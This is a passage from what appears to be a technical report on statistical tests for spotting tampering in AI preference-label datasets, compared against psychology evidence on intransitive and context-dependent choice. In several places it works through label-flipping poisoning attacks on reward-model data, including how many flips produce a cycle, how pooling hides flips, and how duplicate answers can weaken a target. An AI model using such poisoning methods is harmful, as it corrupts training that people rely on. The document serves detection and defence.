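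An attacker could produce the 25 per cent error rate on a versus c by flipping 75 of the 300 labels. If the person already errs on 5 per cent of those choices, flipping 60 correct labels is enough. Across all mixtures of rankings, the smallest attack that could produce these results is 45 flips, which is the 0.15 excess over the limit times the 300 labels for each pair.

With more than five options, choice rates can satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple and still not come from any mixture of rankings. Also, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, people who must pick one of two options can't report indifference, so a violation of the inequality may mean that they lack strict preferences rather than that their preferences are intransitive.

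### Setting the cut-off

The loop condition is an equation, so a departure in either direction counts against it, and the ordinary chi-square distribution gives the right cut-off in large samples. The other two conditions are inequalities, and data that satisfy them fit perfectly. If the true triangle sum is exactly 2, about half of all samples will fall at or below 2 and show no misfit. In the other half, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better the data fit without the constraint, behaves like a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The 5 per cent cut-off is therefore 2.71, not the usual 3.84.

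This half-and-half mixture is the simplest example of a chi-bar-square distribution. When several inequalities meet at a corner, the mixture's weights depend on the corner's shape, so an analyst has to calculate them for each case. Regenwetter and colleagues warn against testing each pair separately, because separate tests produce too many false alarms, and correcting for this quickly makes them too weak to find real violations as the number of options grows.

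False alarms are most likely when people are close to indifferent. If labellers have no preference among three responses, the eight possible combinations of pairwise majorities are equally likely, ignoring ties, and two of them are cycles. A quarter of such datasets will therefore contain a majority cycle, however many labels they have.

Failing to reject weak stochastic transitivity doesn't confirm it, since the dataset may be too small to reveal a violation. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) reverses the usual test by starting from the hypothesis that the condition fails, so a rejection is evidence that it holds. Cases where a choice probability is exactly one half are difficult. If a beats b two times in three, and b beats c equally often, the condition holds when a beats c 50.1 per cent of the time but fails when a and c tie. Because c ties with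 a and a beats b, the condition requires c to at least tie with b, but c loses to b. An earlier test had no guarantee in such cases because its theory excluded them.

### Why counting cycles misleads

Counting the triples of options that form cycles can be a very misleading way to measure misfit, as Regenwetter and colleagues show. If 102 options are numbered from 0 to 101 and higher numbers are always preferred, reversing the choice between 0 and 2 creates one cycle, while reversing the choice between 0 and 101 creates 100. An attacker could cause either by flipping a single label, so the count is a poor guide to the number of flips.

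Some cycles also occur by chance, and how many depends on how much the options differ. With one label for each pair, a population with no preferences produces a cycle 25 per cent of the time, and the 4:2:1 population produces one 18 per cent of the time. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that competitors in real comparisons usually differ in quality, so treating every outcome as a fair coin toss is unrealistic. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, compares its number of cycles with the numbers produced by fair coin tosses and by choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry model, keeping the same number of comparisons for each pair.

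The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. In the 4:2:1 population, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the opposite cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, which is also 4/45. The loop condition guarantees this equality. In the 2/3 cycle, the two probabilities are 8/27 and 1/27.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, develop tests for cyclical preferences that use both the strength and direction of each preference. For a fixed number of options, they report substantially more power than the classical Kendall–Smith test, which counts cyclic triples. They also extend the method to datasets that cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs.

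### Testing all the pairs together

A dataset with 100 responses contains 161,700 triangles, and testing each at the 5 per cent level would produce about 8,000 false alarms. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, instead test the whole table of choice rates at once. (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for the Bradley-Terry model.) They measure the table's distance from the nearest Bradley-Terry model as the Frobenius norm of the errors (the square root of the sum of their squares) divided by n, the number of options. When the 2/3 cycle is compared with equal strengths, all six entries are wrong by 1/6, so the distance is √(6/36)/3, or about 0.14.

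Finding the nearest Bradley-Terry model directly would be awkward, so the test uses a random walk among the options. From option i, the walk moves to option j with a probability proportional to the rate at which j beats i. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the long-run share of time the walk spends at option i, π(i), is proportional to that option's strength. The test then checks, for every pair, whether the rate at which j beats i equals π(j)/(π(i) + π(j)). It needs at least two labels per pair to correct for sampling noise in the squared errors.

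"Minimax" means that they judge a test by its worst case. They look for the smallest distance at which the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at most one half. With n options and k comparisons per pair, this distance is proportional to 1/√(nk), and they prove that no test can improve on this rate when the dataset covers every pair. Quadrupling either the comparisons per pair or the number of options would therefore halve the smallest detectable distance, though covering every pair of four times as many options takes about 16 times as many labels.

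A test based on an average can miss an attack on a single pair. Changing one pair's rate by g alters two entries of the table, so it moves the whole table by at most √2 × g/n. As n grows, this falls faster than the detectable distance, so k would have to grow in proportion to n for the test to detect the attack. Loop sums detect such an attack better. Among 100 responses, the pair a and c belongs to 98 triangles, and 80 flips on that pair would shift all their loop sums by the same amount. In the 4:2:1 triangle, the sum is 6 standard errors from zero, which exceeds the cut-off of about 5.1 that allows for testing all 161,700 triangles.

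Makur and Singh tried their test on simulated data with 12 comparisons per pair and between 32 and 128 options. All pairs were evenly matched, except that each option in the first half had an advantage or disadvantage against one option in the second half. The test's ability to detect these imbalances depended on their size and hardly at all on the number of options, as the theory predicts when the number of altered pairs grows in proportion to the number of options.

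They also tested the model on results from two sports. For one-day cricket matches among eight national teams between 1999 and 2017, the test rejected the model over most of the periods they tried, partly because of home advantage. American football results for 15 teams between 2001 and 2016 fitted the model much better over short periods but not over long ones, probably because the teams' abilities changed. Neither rejection suggests cheating or intransitivity. A preference dataset could fail the test for similar reasons if labellers favour the response shown first or if their instructions change midway.

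*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) applies a related test to a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. Makur and Singh repeatedly split the data at random, fitting the model to one half and testing it on the other. The test statistic exceeded the cut-off in about 10 per cent of splits when they included only a few of the most frequently compared chatbots, and in about 60 per cent when they included 21. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both showed this pattern, so changing the shape of the curve would not remove the misfit.

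### Choices from larger sets

Paired choices can satisfy every loop condition even if people choose differently from a longer menu. Boltzmann rationality also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option c doesn't change the odds of choosing a over b. To test this, an analyst can compare the log-odds of a over b in paired choices with the log-odds among people who picked a or b from a menu of a, b and c.

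With 300 choices of each kind from the 4:2:1 population, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so the odds must change by more than 40 per cent to reach the usual cut-off. The analyst would need about 4,100 choices of each kind for a 10 per cent change to reach it. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) recounts that Luce, who introduced the condition, also estimated that a test would need thousands of observations.

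The formal tests have performed poorly. McFadden, Tye and Train proposed the first in 1977, and later work showed that it was biased even in large samples. The best-known later tests compare the model's estimates with and without one of the options. In simulations, Cheng and Long found that these tests often rejected data that satisfied the condition, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data that violated it.

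Seshadri and Ugander prove that part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a violation could occur in any set of options and the number of possible sets doubles with every option added. They measure the size of a violation by its total variation distance δ from the nearest population that satisfies the condition. A test that covers every possible subset of n options needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. A test that covers only pairs needs a number of choices at least proportional to n/δ².

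Flipping a share δ of the labels moves their distribution by at most δ, so the limit for pairs also applies to detecting corruption. Reliably detecting the hardest attacks that flip at most 1 per cent of labels therefore takes at least on the order of 100 times as many labels as detecting the hardest attacks that flip at most 10 per cent.

### Datasets with one label per pair

Most of these tests need repeated labels or closed loops, and many AI preference datasets have neither. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 labels.

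If each response has its own score, a dataset whose comparisons form no loops can't contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because the model only requires log-odds to cancel around loops. Giving every winner a higher score than the response it beat will fit any set of labels, even if an attacker has reversed them all.

Reward models avoid this problem by pooling information across responses. Sun and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which an embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers and a neural network computes a score from them. Similar responses get similar scores, so a label for one pair is also evidence about others. They prove that the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the embedding contains everything the score depends on, that the score varies smoothly with the embedding, and that the differences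 between annotators' biases follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt. The last assumption amounts to the Bradley-Terry model, so the proof is not evidence that people choose that way.

An analyst could also pool responses by type and test the types for cycles, but this assumes that the choice rate between two types is the same for every prompt. Suppose that, two times in three, labellers choose detailed answers over plain ones on medical questions, plain over funny on coding questions, and funny over detailed on requests for party invitations. If the dataset contains only those comparisons, pooling the prompts produces the 2/3 cycle even without tampering or intransitive preferences.

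Pooling can also hide an attack. In a group with 300 labels per pair, 80 flipped labels on a versus c put the loop sum 6 standard errors from zero. If additional clean labels bring the group to 3,000 per pair, the same flips put the sum only 2.3 standard errors from zero. Smaller groups would keep the attack visible, but each would have fewer labels for estimating the rates.

The analyst can also check predictions on labels the model has not seen, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* does by holding out a fifth of its pairs at a time. For a dataset with one label per pair, the analyst can group the held-out labels by predicted probability and see whether responses with a predicted 80 per cent chance of winning win 80 per cent of the time. If the predictions are poor, the cause could be the embedding, the network, the choice model or flipped labels. Predictions can also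 be good despite an attack, because a random split leaves flipped labels in both parts, and a model that has learned an attacker's pattern from one part will predict it correctly in the other.

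## Comparing the misfit with evidence on intransitive choice

A cycle in a set of preference labels is more suspicious if honest people rarely choose in cycles. Psychologists and economists have looked for such cycles since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between simple lotteries. Their experiments suggest that few people have stable cyclic preferences among ordinary options, but carefully chosen options can make cycles common.

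### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky starts with a rule that can make a sensible person choose in cycles. An employer cares more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence test scores are imprecise. The employer therefore picks the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose applicants x, y and z score 120, 122 and 124 and have six, four and two years of experience. The employer picks x over y and y over z on experience, but z over x on intelligence.

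Tversky created the same conflict with five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize in dollars, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose e. Anyone who did both would be choosing in a cycle.

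Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the 10 possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 80 per cent, c over d 95 per cent and d over e every time, but chose a over e only 25 per cent of the time. Another explained that he took the higher prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. When Tversky asked him whether this might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

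Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's tests the violation was significant for five of them. Those tests used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which gives the wrong cut-offs for inequalities. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested the triangle inequality and found only one significant violation. That participant always chose d over e, chose a over d 60 per cent of the time and chose e over a 75 per cent of the time, for a triangle sum of 2.35.

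It is still disputed how many of Tversky's participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer and more accurate methods give three significant violations, and that a Bayesian analysis found strong evidence against the condition for six participants. Twenty choices per pair are too few to settle the count. For five of the six people whose choices violated the condition, a model that satisfies it and a model that breaks it both fit well. Even the higher counts don't show how common violations are among people in general, because Tversky selected the participants most likely to produce cycles.

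### A consistent person whose choices form a cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate another source of cycles with a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two places each time. In 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. These rates match the 2/3 cycle, and Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

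She had gone to the nearer place each time. On Mondays she taught beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library, and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. From the library, the coffee shop is closer than the alumni centre, and from the coffee shop, the alumni centre is closer than the library. Each classroom gives a consistent ranking by distance, but for each pair in the cycle, the same place is nearer from two of the three classrooms. If Jim had sorted her choices by weekday, the contradictions would have disappeared. Labellers could behave the same way if they judge responses by different standards on different days or for different tasks.

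Jim considers switching to another adviser, who chose the alumni centre over the library 90 per cent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent. The adviser's majority choices form no cycle, but he can't always be going to the nearer place, because given the first two rates he would then choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 per cent of the time. His choices could still come from a fixed ranking with occasional slips, as Birnbaum (2021) shows with the same three rates in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*.

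### How often ordinary choices form cycles

Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined 107 datasets that pooled choices from many participants. In 12 of them, the choice rates fell outside what a mixture of rankings can produce, but the departure was significant in only 4, no more than a 5 per cent test would give by chance. This is low given that many of the original experimenters were trying to produce intransitive choices, though some let participants go back and change their answers, which could have removed some cycles. Majority cycles may also be more common than these violations, because a mixture of rankings can produce them.

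Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 undergraduates without screening them, and had each make 20 choices per pair of gambles in three sets of five. Two sets offered cash, one with Tversky's prizes updated to 2007 dollars and the other with gambles of equal expected value. The third offered prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One person's choices departed significantly from every mixture of rankings in both cash sets, and nobody's did in the third set. A weak test is unlikely to explain why so few people departed, because in simulations with the same number of choices, the test rejected 76.6 per cent of randomly chosen populations that no mixture could produce.

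Single rounds of choices still contained many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each participant's first answers to all the pairs into one round, the second answers into another, and so on. About 11 per cent of the triples in each cash set were cyclic, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in the third set. Individual rates in the cash sets ranged from zero to nearly 28 per cent, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. It is therefore not unusual for a tenth of one labeller's triples to be cyclic, at least when the options are close in value.

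### Keeping each person's answers together

Birnbaum (2011) objects in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that choice rates alone cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive. For example, two people might each compare a, b and c in 100 sessions. One follows the rankings abc, bca and cab about equally often. The other prefers a to b, b to c and c to a in 66 sessions, and has the opposite preferences in the other 34. The second person's preferences are never transitive, yet the two people's choice rates are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality. An analyst can tell the two people apart only by keeping the three answers from each session together.

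Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person has one set of true preferences, transitive or not, during a short session and makes independent errors when reporting them. An analyst can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice in a session. The two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) if the person errs with probability e. If 18 per cent of the pairs disagree, the error rate is 10 per cent.

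Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so asking them twice gives 64 possible combinations. The analyst finds the three error rates and the frequencies of the eight true patterns that best explain how often each combination occurs.

Repeating the questions makes errors much easier to distinguish from cyclic preferences. A person with the ranking abc who errs on 10 per cent of questions produces a cycle in 9 per cent of rounds, but the same cycle in both rounds in only 0.7 per cent of sessions. A person with the same error rate whose true preferences are cyclic would repeat the cycle in 53 per cent of sessions. An attacker can still mislead the analyst, because labels flipped independently at random look like errors, and flipping both answers to the same question looks like a true preference.

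In 2007, Birnbaum and Gutierrez used this approach to study choices between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. They estimated that only 1 per cent of participants were truly intransitive. Of the 183 participants who contradicted themselves at most once in ten repeated choices, 77 per cent had the same transitive ranking and 9 per cent had the opposite one.

Regenwetter and colleagues' test also assumes that every choice is a fresh draw from the person's rankings. Birnbaum found evidence against this in their data. For 15 of the 18 participants, choices tended to match more between rounds close together than between rounds further apart. People seem to keep a ranking for a while before changing it, as Jim's adviser did from one weekday to the next.

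### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed options to produce cycles, which made them much more common. They built ten sets of three lotteries, plus an eleventh as a control. The ten sets were inspired by a mathematical paradox in which each of three options is more likely than not to beat the next in a circle. Every lottery had three equally likely outcomes. In the fourth set, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. A person who always picked the lottery more likely to pay more would therefore choose in a cycle.

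A hundred students compared the lotteries in every set twice. On average, 26.5 per cent of their answer patterns in the ten designed sets were cycles, compared with 6 per cent in the control and about 60 per cent in the fourth set. Most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction expected from people who pick the likelier winner. Students chose Y over X 71.5 per cent of the time, Z over Y 64.5 per cent and X over Z 73 per cent. These rates give a triangle sum of 2.09, which is higher than that of the 2/3 cycle, so a cycle as strong as the 2/3 cycle is not in itself a sign of tampering.

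An average of 26.5 per cent is close to what coin tosses would produce, but the students were too consistent to have been guessing. Across the ten designed sets, they gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cycles. Coin tosses would have produced about 125 repeated patterns, including 31 cycles. The 51 most consistent students also averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the rest averaged 4.6. If errors had caused most of the cycles, we would expect the less consistent students to have produced more.

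Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in 3 of the 11 sets. He estimated that 51 per cent of students truly had the most common cycle in the fourth set, and that an average of 18 per cent had the corresponding cycle across all the sets. The 51 per cent estimate is uncertain because his model fitted the fourth set poorly. Students produced that cycle less often in the second round, after a task that required them to rank the three lotteries.

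Small changes in the lotteries had a large effect on the number of cycles. In another set, Butler and Pogrebna raised X's lowest prize from £3 to £5 and changed Z's prizes to £30, £3 and £3. That set had 42 cycles out of 200, compared with 119 in the fourth set.

The rates also differed greatly between groups of people. In April 2020, Birnbaum gave four of the sets to another group of students, with the prizes in dollars, and asked every question 60 times. The estimated frequency of the most common cycle in Butler and Pogrebna's fourth set was only 2 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the earlier group. Even so, 7 of the 22 students he analysed had significantly intransitive preferences at least some of the time, and three of them satisfied the triangle inequality.

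Some of these students' honest answers would look suspicious in a labelling project. One student gave varied answers for most of the experiment, then gave the same cyclic answers for all four sets throughout the last eight of the 30 sessions. An analyst might take this sudden change as evidence that someone else had started using the account. Five others failed more than half of the check questions, in which one lottery was plainly better. Two of them failed every check question but were 99 per cent consistent, apparently because they always chose the lottery with the less variable prizes.

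### How many cycles random procedures produce

A low rate of cycles doesn't establish that people have stable rankings. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study a person who compares two lotteries by sampling one outcome from each and choosing the lottery with the better outcome. The person takes new samples for every comparison and has no fixed ranking of the lotteries. Rubinstein and Segal prove that three such comparisons form a cycle at most 8/27 (29.6 per cent) of the time.

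Their example reaches this limit. Lottery A pays 4 one time in three and otherwise pays 1, B pays 3 two times in three and otherwise pays 0, and C always pays 2. The person chooses A over B with probability 5/9, B over C with probability 2/3, and C over A with probability 2/3. These three choices form a cycle, which occurs with probability 20/81. The opposite cycle has probability 4/81, so the total probability of a cycle is 24/81, or 8/27.

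If the person instead draws a ranking at random for each comparison, the limit is 1/3, which is reached when the three rankings abc, bca and cab are equally likely. Memory reduces the number of cycles. If the person in the sampling procedure remembers the outcome sampled for the lottery carried over from the previous comparison, the limit falls from 8/27 to 1/4.

The rate of about 60 per cent in Butler and Pogrebna's fourth set is too high for either random procedure. But a rate above one third does not always rule out a fixed ranking. A person who always reports preferring a to b and b to c, but guesses between a and c, will produce a cycle half the time. A fixed ranking can't produce cycles more than half the time unless the person gets at least one pair wrong more often than right.

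### Small trade-offs and pooled rankings

Tversky's cycles depend on a chain of small trade-offs. At each step from e back to a, the participant accepts a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a larger prize, but the total drop in the chance of winning is large enough that they prefer e to a. The spacing of the options therefore matters. In a separate group of 36 undergraduates, 13 showed the predicted pattern with the original gambles, 6 when the chances were further apart, and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

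Birnbaum doubts that people deliberately ignore small differences, and suspects that two nearly equal discs look the same to them. Both explanations predict cycles when people overlook each small difference but notice the total.

Similar cycles could occur with text. Suppose labellers compare five answers to a medical question, each slightly easier to read and slightly less accurate than the one before. They might prefer the more readable answer in each adjacent pair, yet prefer the first answer to the last because the loss of accuracy has become obvious.

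In a chain like this, we expect preferences to change gradually as the options get further apart. One of Tversky's participants chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, a over c 70 per cent, a over d 45 per cent and a over e 15 per cent. An attacker who flipped labels only on a versus e would leave the other three rates unchanged, so the change would probably be more abrupt. The attacker could imitate a gradual change, but only by flipping labels on more pairs.

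Pooling can produce a cycle without a chain of small trade-offs. The three groups whose pooled labels form the 2/3 cycle could judge by accuracy, readability and friendliness respectively, and the answers could differ greatly. This cycle disappears when the analyst separates the groups, whereas a cycle from small trade-offs can remain in the choices of one person who always judges the same way.

Pooling can also hide cycles. In Birnbaum's example, one third of people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third have the opposite cycle, and the rest rank X above Y above Z. Overall, two thirds of people choose X over Y, two thirds choose Y over Z, and two thirds choose X over Z. These rates satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

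### Judging a cycle in labels on text

A cycle among responses of similar quality is weak evidence of tampering, especially if labellers must trade one attribute against another. A cycle is more surprising when the responses differ clearly in quality, the same labellers repeat it, and it remains after the analyst separates groups and tasks. Even then, the analyst has to consider how common attacks are. Suppose attackers have altered one dataset in 100, every attack produces a significant violation of the triangle inequality, and honest datasets violate it 4 times in 107, the rate in Regenwetter and colleagues' review. About four out of five violations would then come from honest datasets.

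The rates from lottery experiments may not apply to text. A lottery has only a few prizes and probabilities, which the experimenter can arrange to create a conflict. Two answers to a question can differ in accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, so labellers have more to trade off, but answers sampled from a language model are unlikely to form a chain of small steps. Labellers may also read long answers less carefully than participants examine three prizes, which would add errors. The drop from 51 to 2 per cent for nearly the same lotteries suggests that even a rate measured on text could change greatly with the labellers and the instructions.

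These experiments are therefore evidence that honest people can produce a strong cycle, but they are not a good basis for estimating how often labellers will. A better estimate would come from the rate of cycles elsewhere in the same project, among similar responses whose labels the suspected attacker could not have changed.

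## Comparing the misfit with evidence on context-dependent choice

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a choice depends only on the two options in the pair. But choices can also depend on the other options on display, the wording of the question, the order of the answers and what people believe about the situation. These context effects can make honest labels fail a test of fit even when no cycle appears. Some of them are weaker than commonly believed, so an analyst needs to know when an effect occurs before attributing a misfit to it.

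### How a third option changes a choice

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer. The cheap one costs $1.80 and has a quality score of 50 out of 100, and the expensive one costs $2.60 and scores 70. Customers buy the two equally often until the shop adds a third beer. The table uses invented sales figures to show three effects the third beer can have.

| Third beer | Effect | Cheap | Dear | Third | Odds of cheap over dear |
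|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 50 | | 1.00 |
| $1.80, quality 40 | Attraction | 58 | 40 | 2 | 1.45 |
| $3.40, quality 90 | Compromise | 30 | 45 | 25 | 0.67 |
| $1.90, quality 52 | Similarity | 26 | 49 | 25 | 0.53 |

In the attraction effect, the new beer is a decoy that costs the same as the cheap beer but is worse. Almost nobody buys it, but it makes the cheap beer look better. In the compromise effect, the expensive beer sells better relative to the cheap one because it is now the middle option. In the similarity effect, the new beer takes most of its customers from the beer it resembles.

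All three effects change the odds between the original beers, so they break independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Boltzmann rationality requires. The attraction effect also breaks a weaker condition called regularity:

P(x from a larger menu) ≤ P(x from a smaller menu)

The Boltzmann model satisfies regularity because a new option adds a positive term to the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top unchanged. Mixtures of rankings satisfy it too, since anyone who ranks a beer first among three also ranks it first when one of the others is missing. So no mixture of rankings can explain a rise from 50 customers to 58. A mixture can easily explain the similarity row. It can also explain the compromise row, but only if 20 of the 25 people who buy the $3.40 beer rank the $1.80 beer second and the middle one last.

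Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which breaks regularity. A decoy that some buyers choose can improve the target's odds of being chosen over its competitor while reducing the target's share of all choices.

These effects should matter little if labellers see only two answers at a time, although labellers may remember answers from earlier pairs. The effects could explain the misfit if the interface shows several answers at once and the project converts the choices into pairs.

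### The attraction effect and its replications

According to Rath and colleagues in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy*, Luce observed in 1977 that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that data had not yet contradicted. Huber, Payne and Puto then tried to find violations of regularity in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked 153 business students to choose among options within each of six categories (cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets), where each option had two attributes. The cheap beer, the expensive beer and the decoy in the table above come from their materials.

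Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. Decoys that were even worse than the target on its weak attribute, such as the beer with a quality of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. A decoy that matched the target's quality at a higher price raised it by only 4 points.

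The effect was smaller when Huber and colleagues compared the same students' choices with and without decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoys and 53 per cent when 93 students chose again without them two weeks later. Some students may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect. An attacker would have to flip about 28 of a pair's 300 labels to move its choice rate by the larger figure of 9.2 points.

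Later researchers found that the effect depends heavily on how people learn about the options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 38 studies for *The Limits of Attraction*. In some, they changed only how they presented the options. For instance, participants saw the chance of winning a gamble either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. The table gives the target's share of choices.

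| Target | Presentation | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Numerical picture rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Sample image | 53% | 35% |
| Grape drink | Tasting | 53% | 39% |
| Bottled water | Picture of the bottle | 70% | 52% |

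The last three rows suggest a repulsion effect, in which a bad option makes a similar one less popular. For example, adding diluted grape drink seemed to put people off the normal version. Only the drop in popularity for bottled water was statistically significant, and the drop for televisions did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 4,000 people online.

Across the whole project, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases that used only numbers. They found it in two of the five cases that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions, and in none of the 27 where people saw, tasted or touched at least one attribute. They also failed to reproduce five earlier results obtained with realistic options.

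In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the effect 91 times across 23 product classes. Only 11 attempts produced it reliably, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. The effect was much smaller when they used pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) likewise describes the effect as large when the options are numerical but very rare when they are images or real objects.

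In *When the Good Looks Bad*, Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) ran four preregistered experiments on perceptual decisions to study when a poor option (a decoy) makes people less likely to choose a similar but better one. They found that both the design of the options and their arrangement on the display influenced people's choices. The same kind of decoy can therefore help the better option in one interface and harm it in another.

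In *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson replies that failures to replicate the effect are unsurprising when people care more about something else or are unlikely to notice that the decoy is inferior. He maintains that well-designed studies often find the effect, particularly when price is one of the attributes. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that researchers have studied it only among people who are close to indifferent, and that clear preferences should weaken it. In *Fast Then Slow*, they encouraged participants to choose quickly and let them revise their choices, and the effect first grew and then shrank over time.

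We would expect a decoy to most influence hurried choices between answers of similar quality, especially if the interface shows numerical ratings beside them. Text without such ratings is probably similar to the descriptions that weakened the effect. When Frederick and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that described quality in both words and numbers, they found an attraction effect, but it disappeared when they removed the numbers. An analyst should therefore not assume that a decoy could have moved labels on text by 9 points. Collecting labels with and without the suspected decoy would give a better estimate of its effect.

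### Copies and near copies

The similarity effect is strongest when the new option is a copy. Suppose labellers split evenly between answers x and y, and an interface then adds a reworded version of x. The rewording gives nobody a new reason to prefer x's content, so we would expect half of the labellers to keep choosing y. The Boltzmann model assigns all three answers equal strength and predicts that only a third will choose y. Huber and colleagues credit Debreu and McFadden with identifying cases where a new option doesn't draw from existing options in proportion to their shares, as the model assumes.

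A learner that relies on the assumption makes the opposite mistake. Language models often produce several versions of one answer, so suppose labellers see nine versions of x and one y. If half the labellers choose y and the rest split evenly among the nine versions of x, each version gets 1/18 of the choices. The learner concludes that y is nine times as strong as any version of x, although labellers like x and y equally. Someone who controls which answers labellers see could exploit this without changing any labels, by adding copies of the answer they want to weaken.

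Showing answers in pairs prevents copies from splitting the vote, but near copies can still violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose someone adds an obvious factual error to a copy of answer x. Labellers choose the original over the flawed copy 98 per cent of the time, because the error is the only difference. They still divide evenly between x and y, and they choose y over the flawed copy 60 per cent of the time, because some prefer x's approach despite the error.

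Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of x over its flawed version should be 1.5 to 1 (1 × 1.5), but they are 49 to 1. The log-odds around this loop sum to about 3.5, compared with 2.08 for the 2/3 cycle. Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality both hold, so people with ordinary rankings could have produced these labels. To produce the same choice rates from a Bradley-Terry population, an attacker would have to flip at least 114 of 900 labels.

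Huber and colleagues describe the general problem. If people never choose a flawed version of x over x itself, the two must be infinitely far apart on any scale of scores, so a third option y can't be at a finite distance from both. An analyst can test this explanation by leaving out the comparisons between near copies. If the model fits the remaining pairs, those comparisons caused the misfit, and corruption could be responsible only if it targeted exactly the pairs that differ by one obvious flaw.

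### Being wrong about what people could choose

A learner can also be mistaken about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper, bigger bag on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

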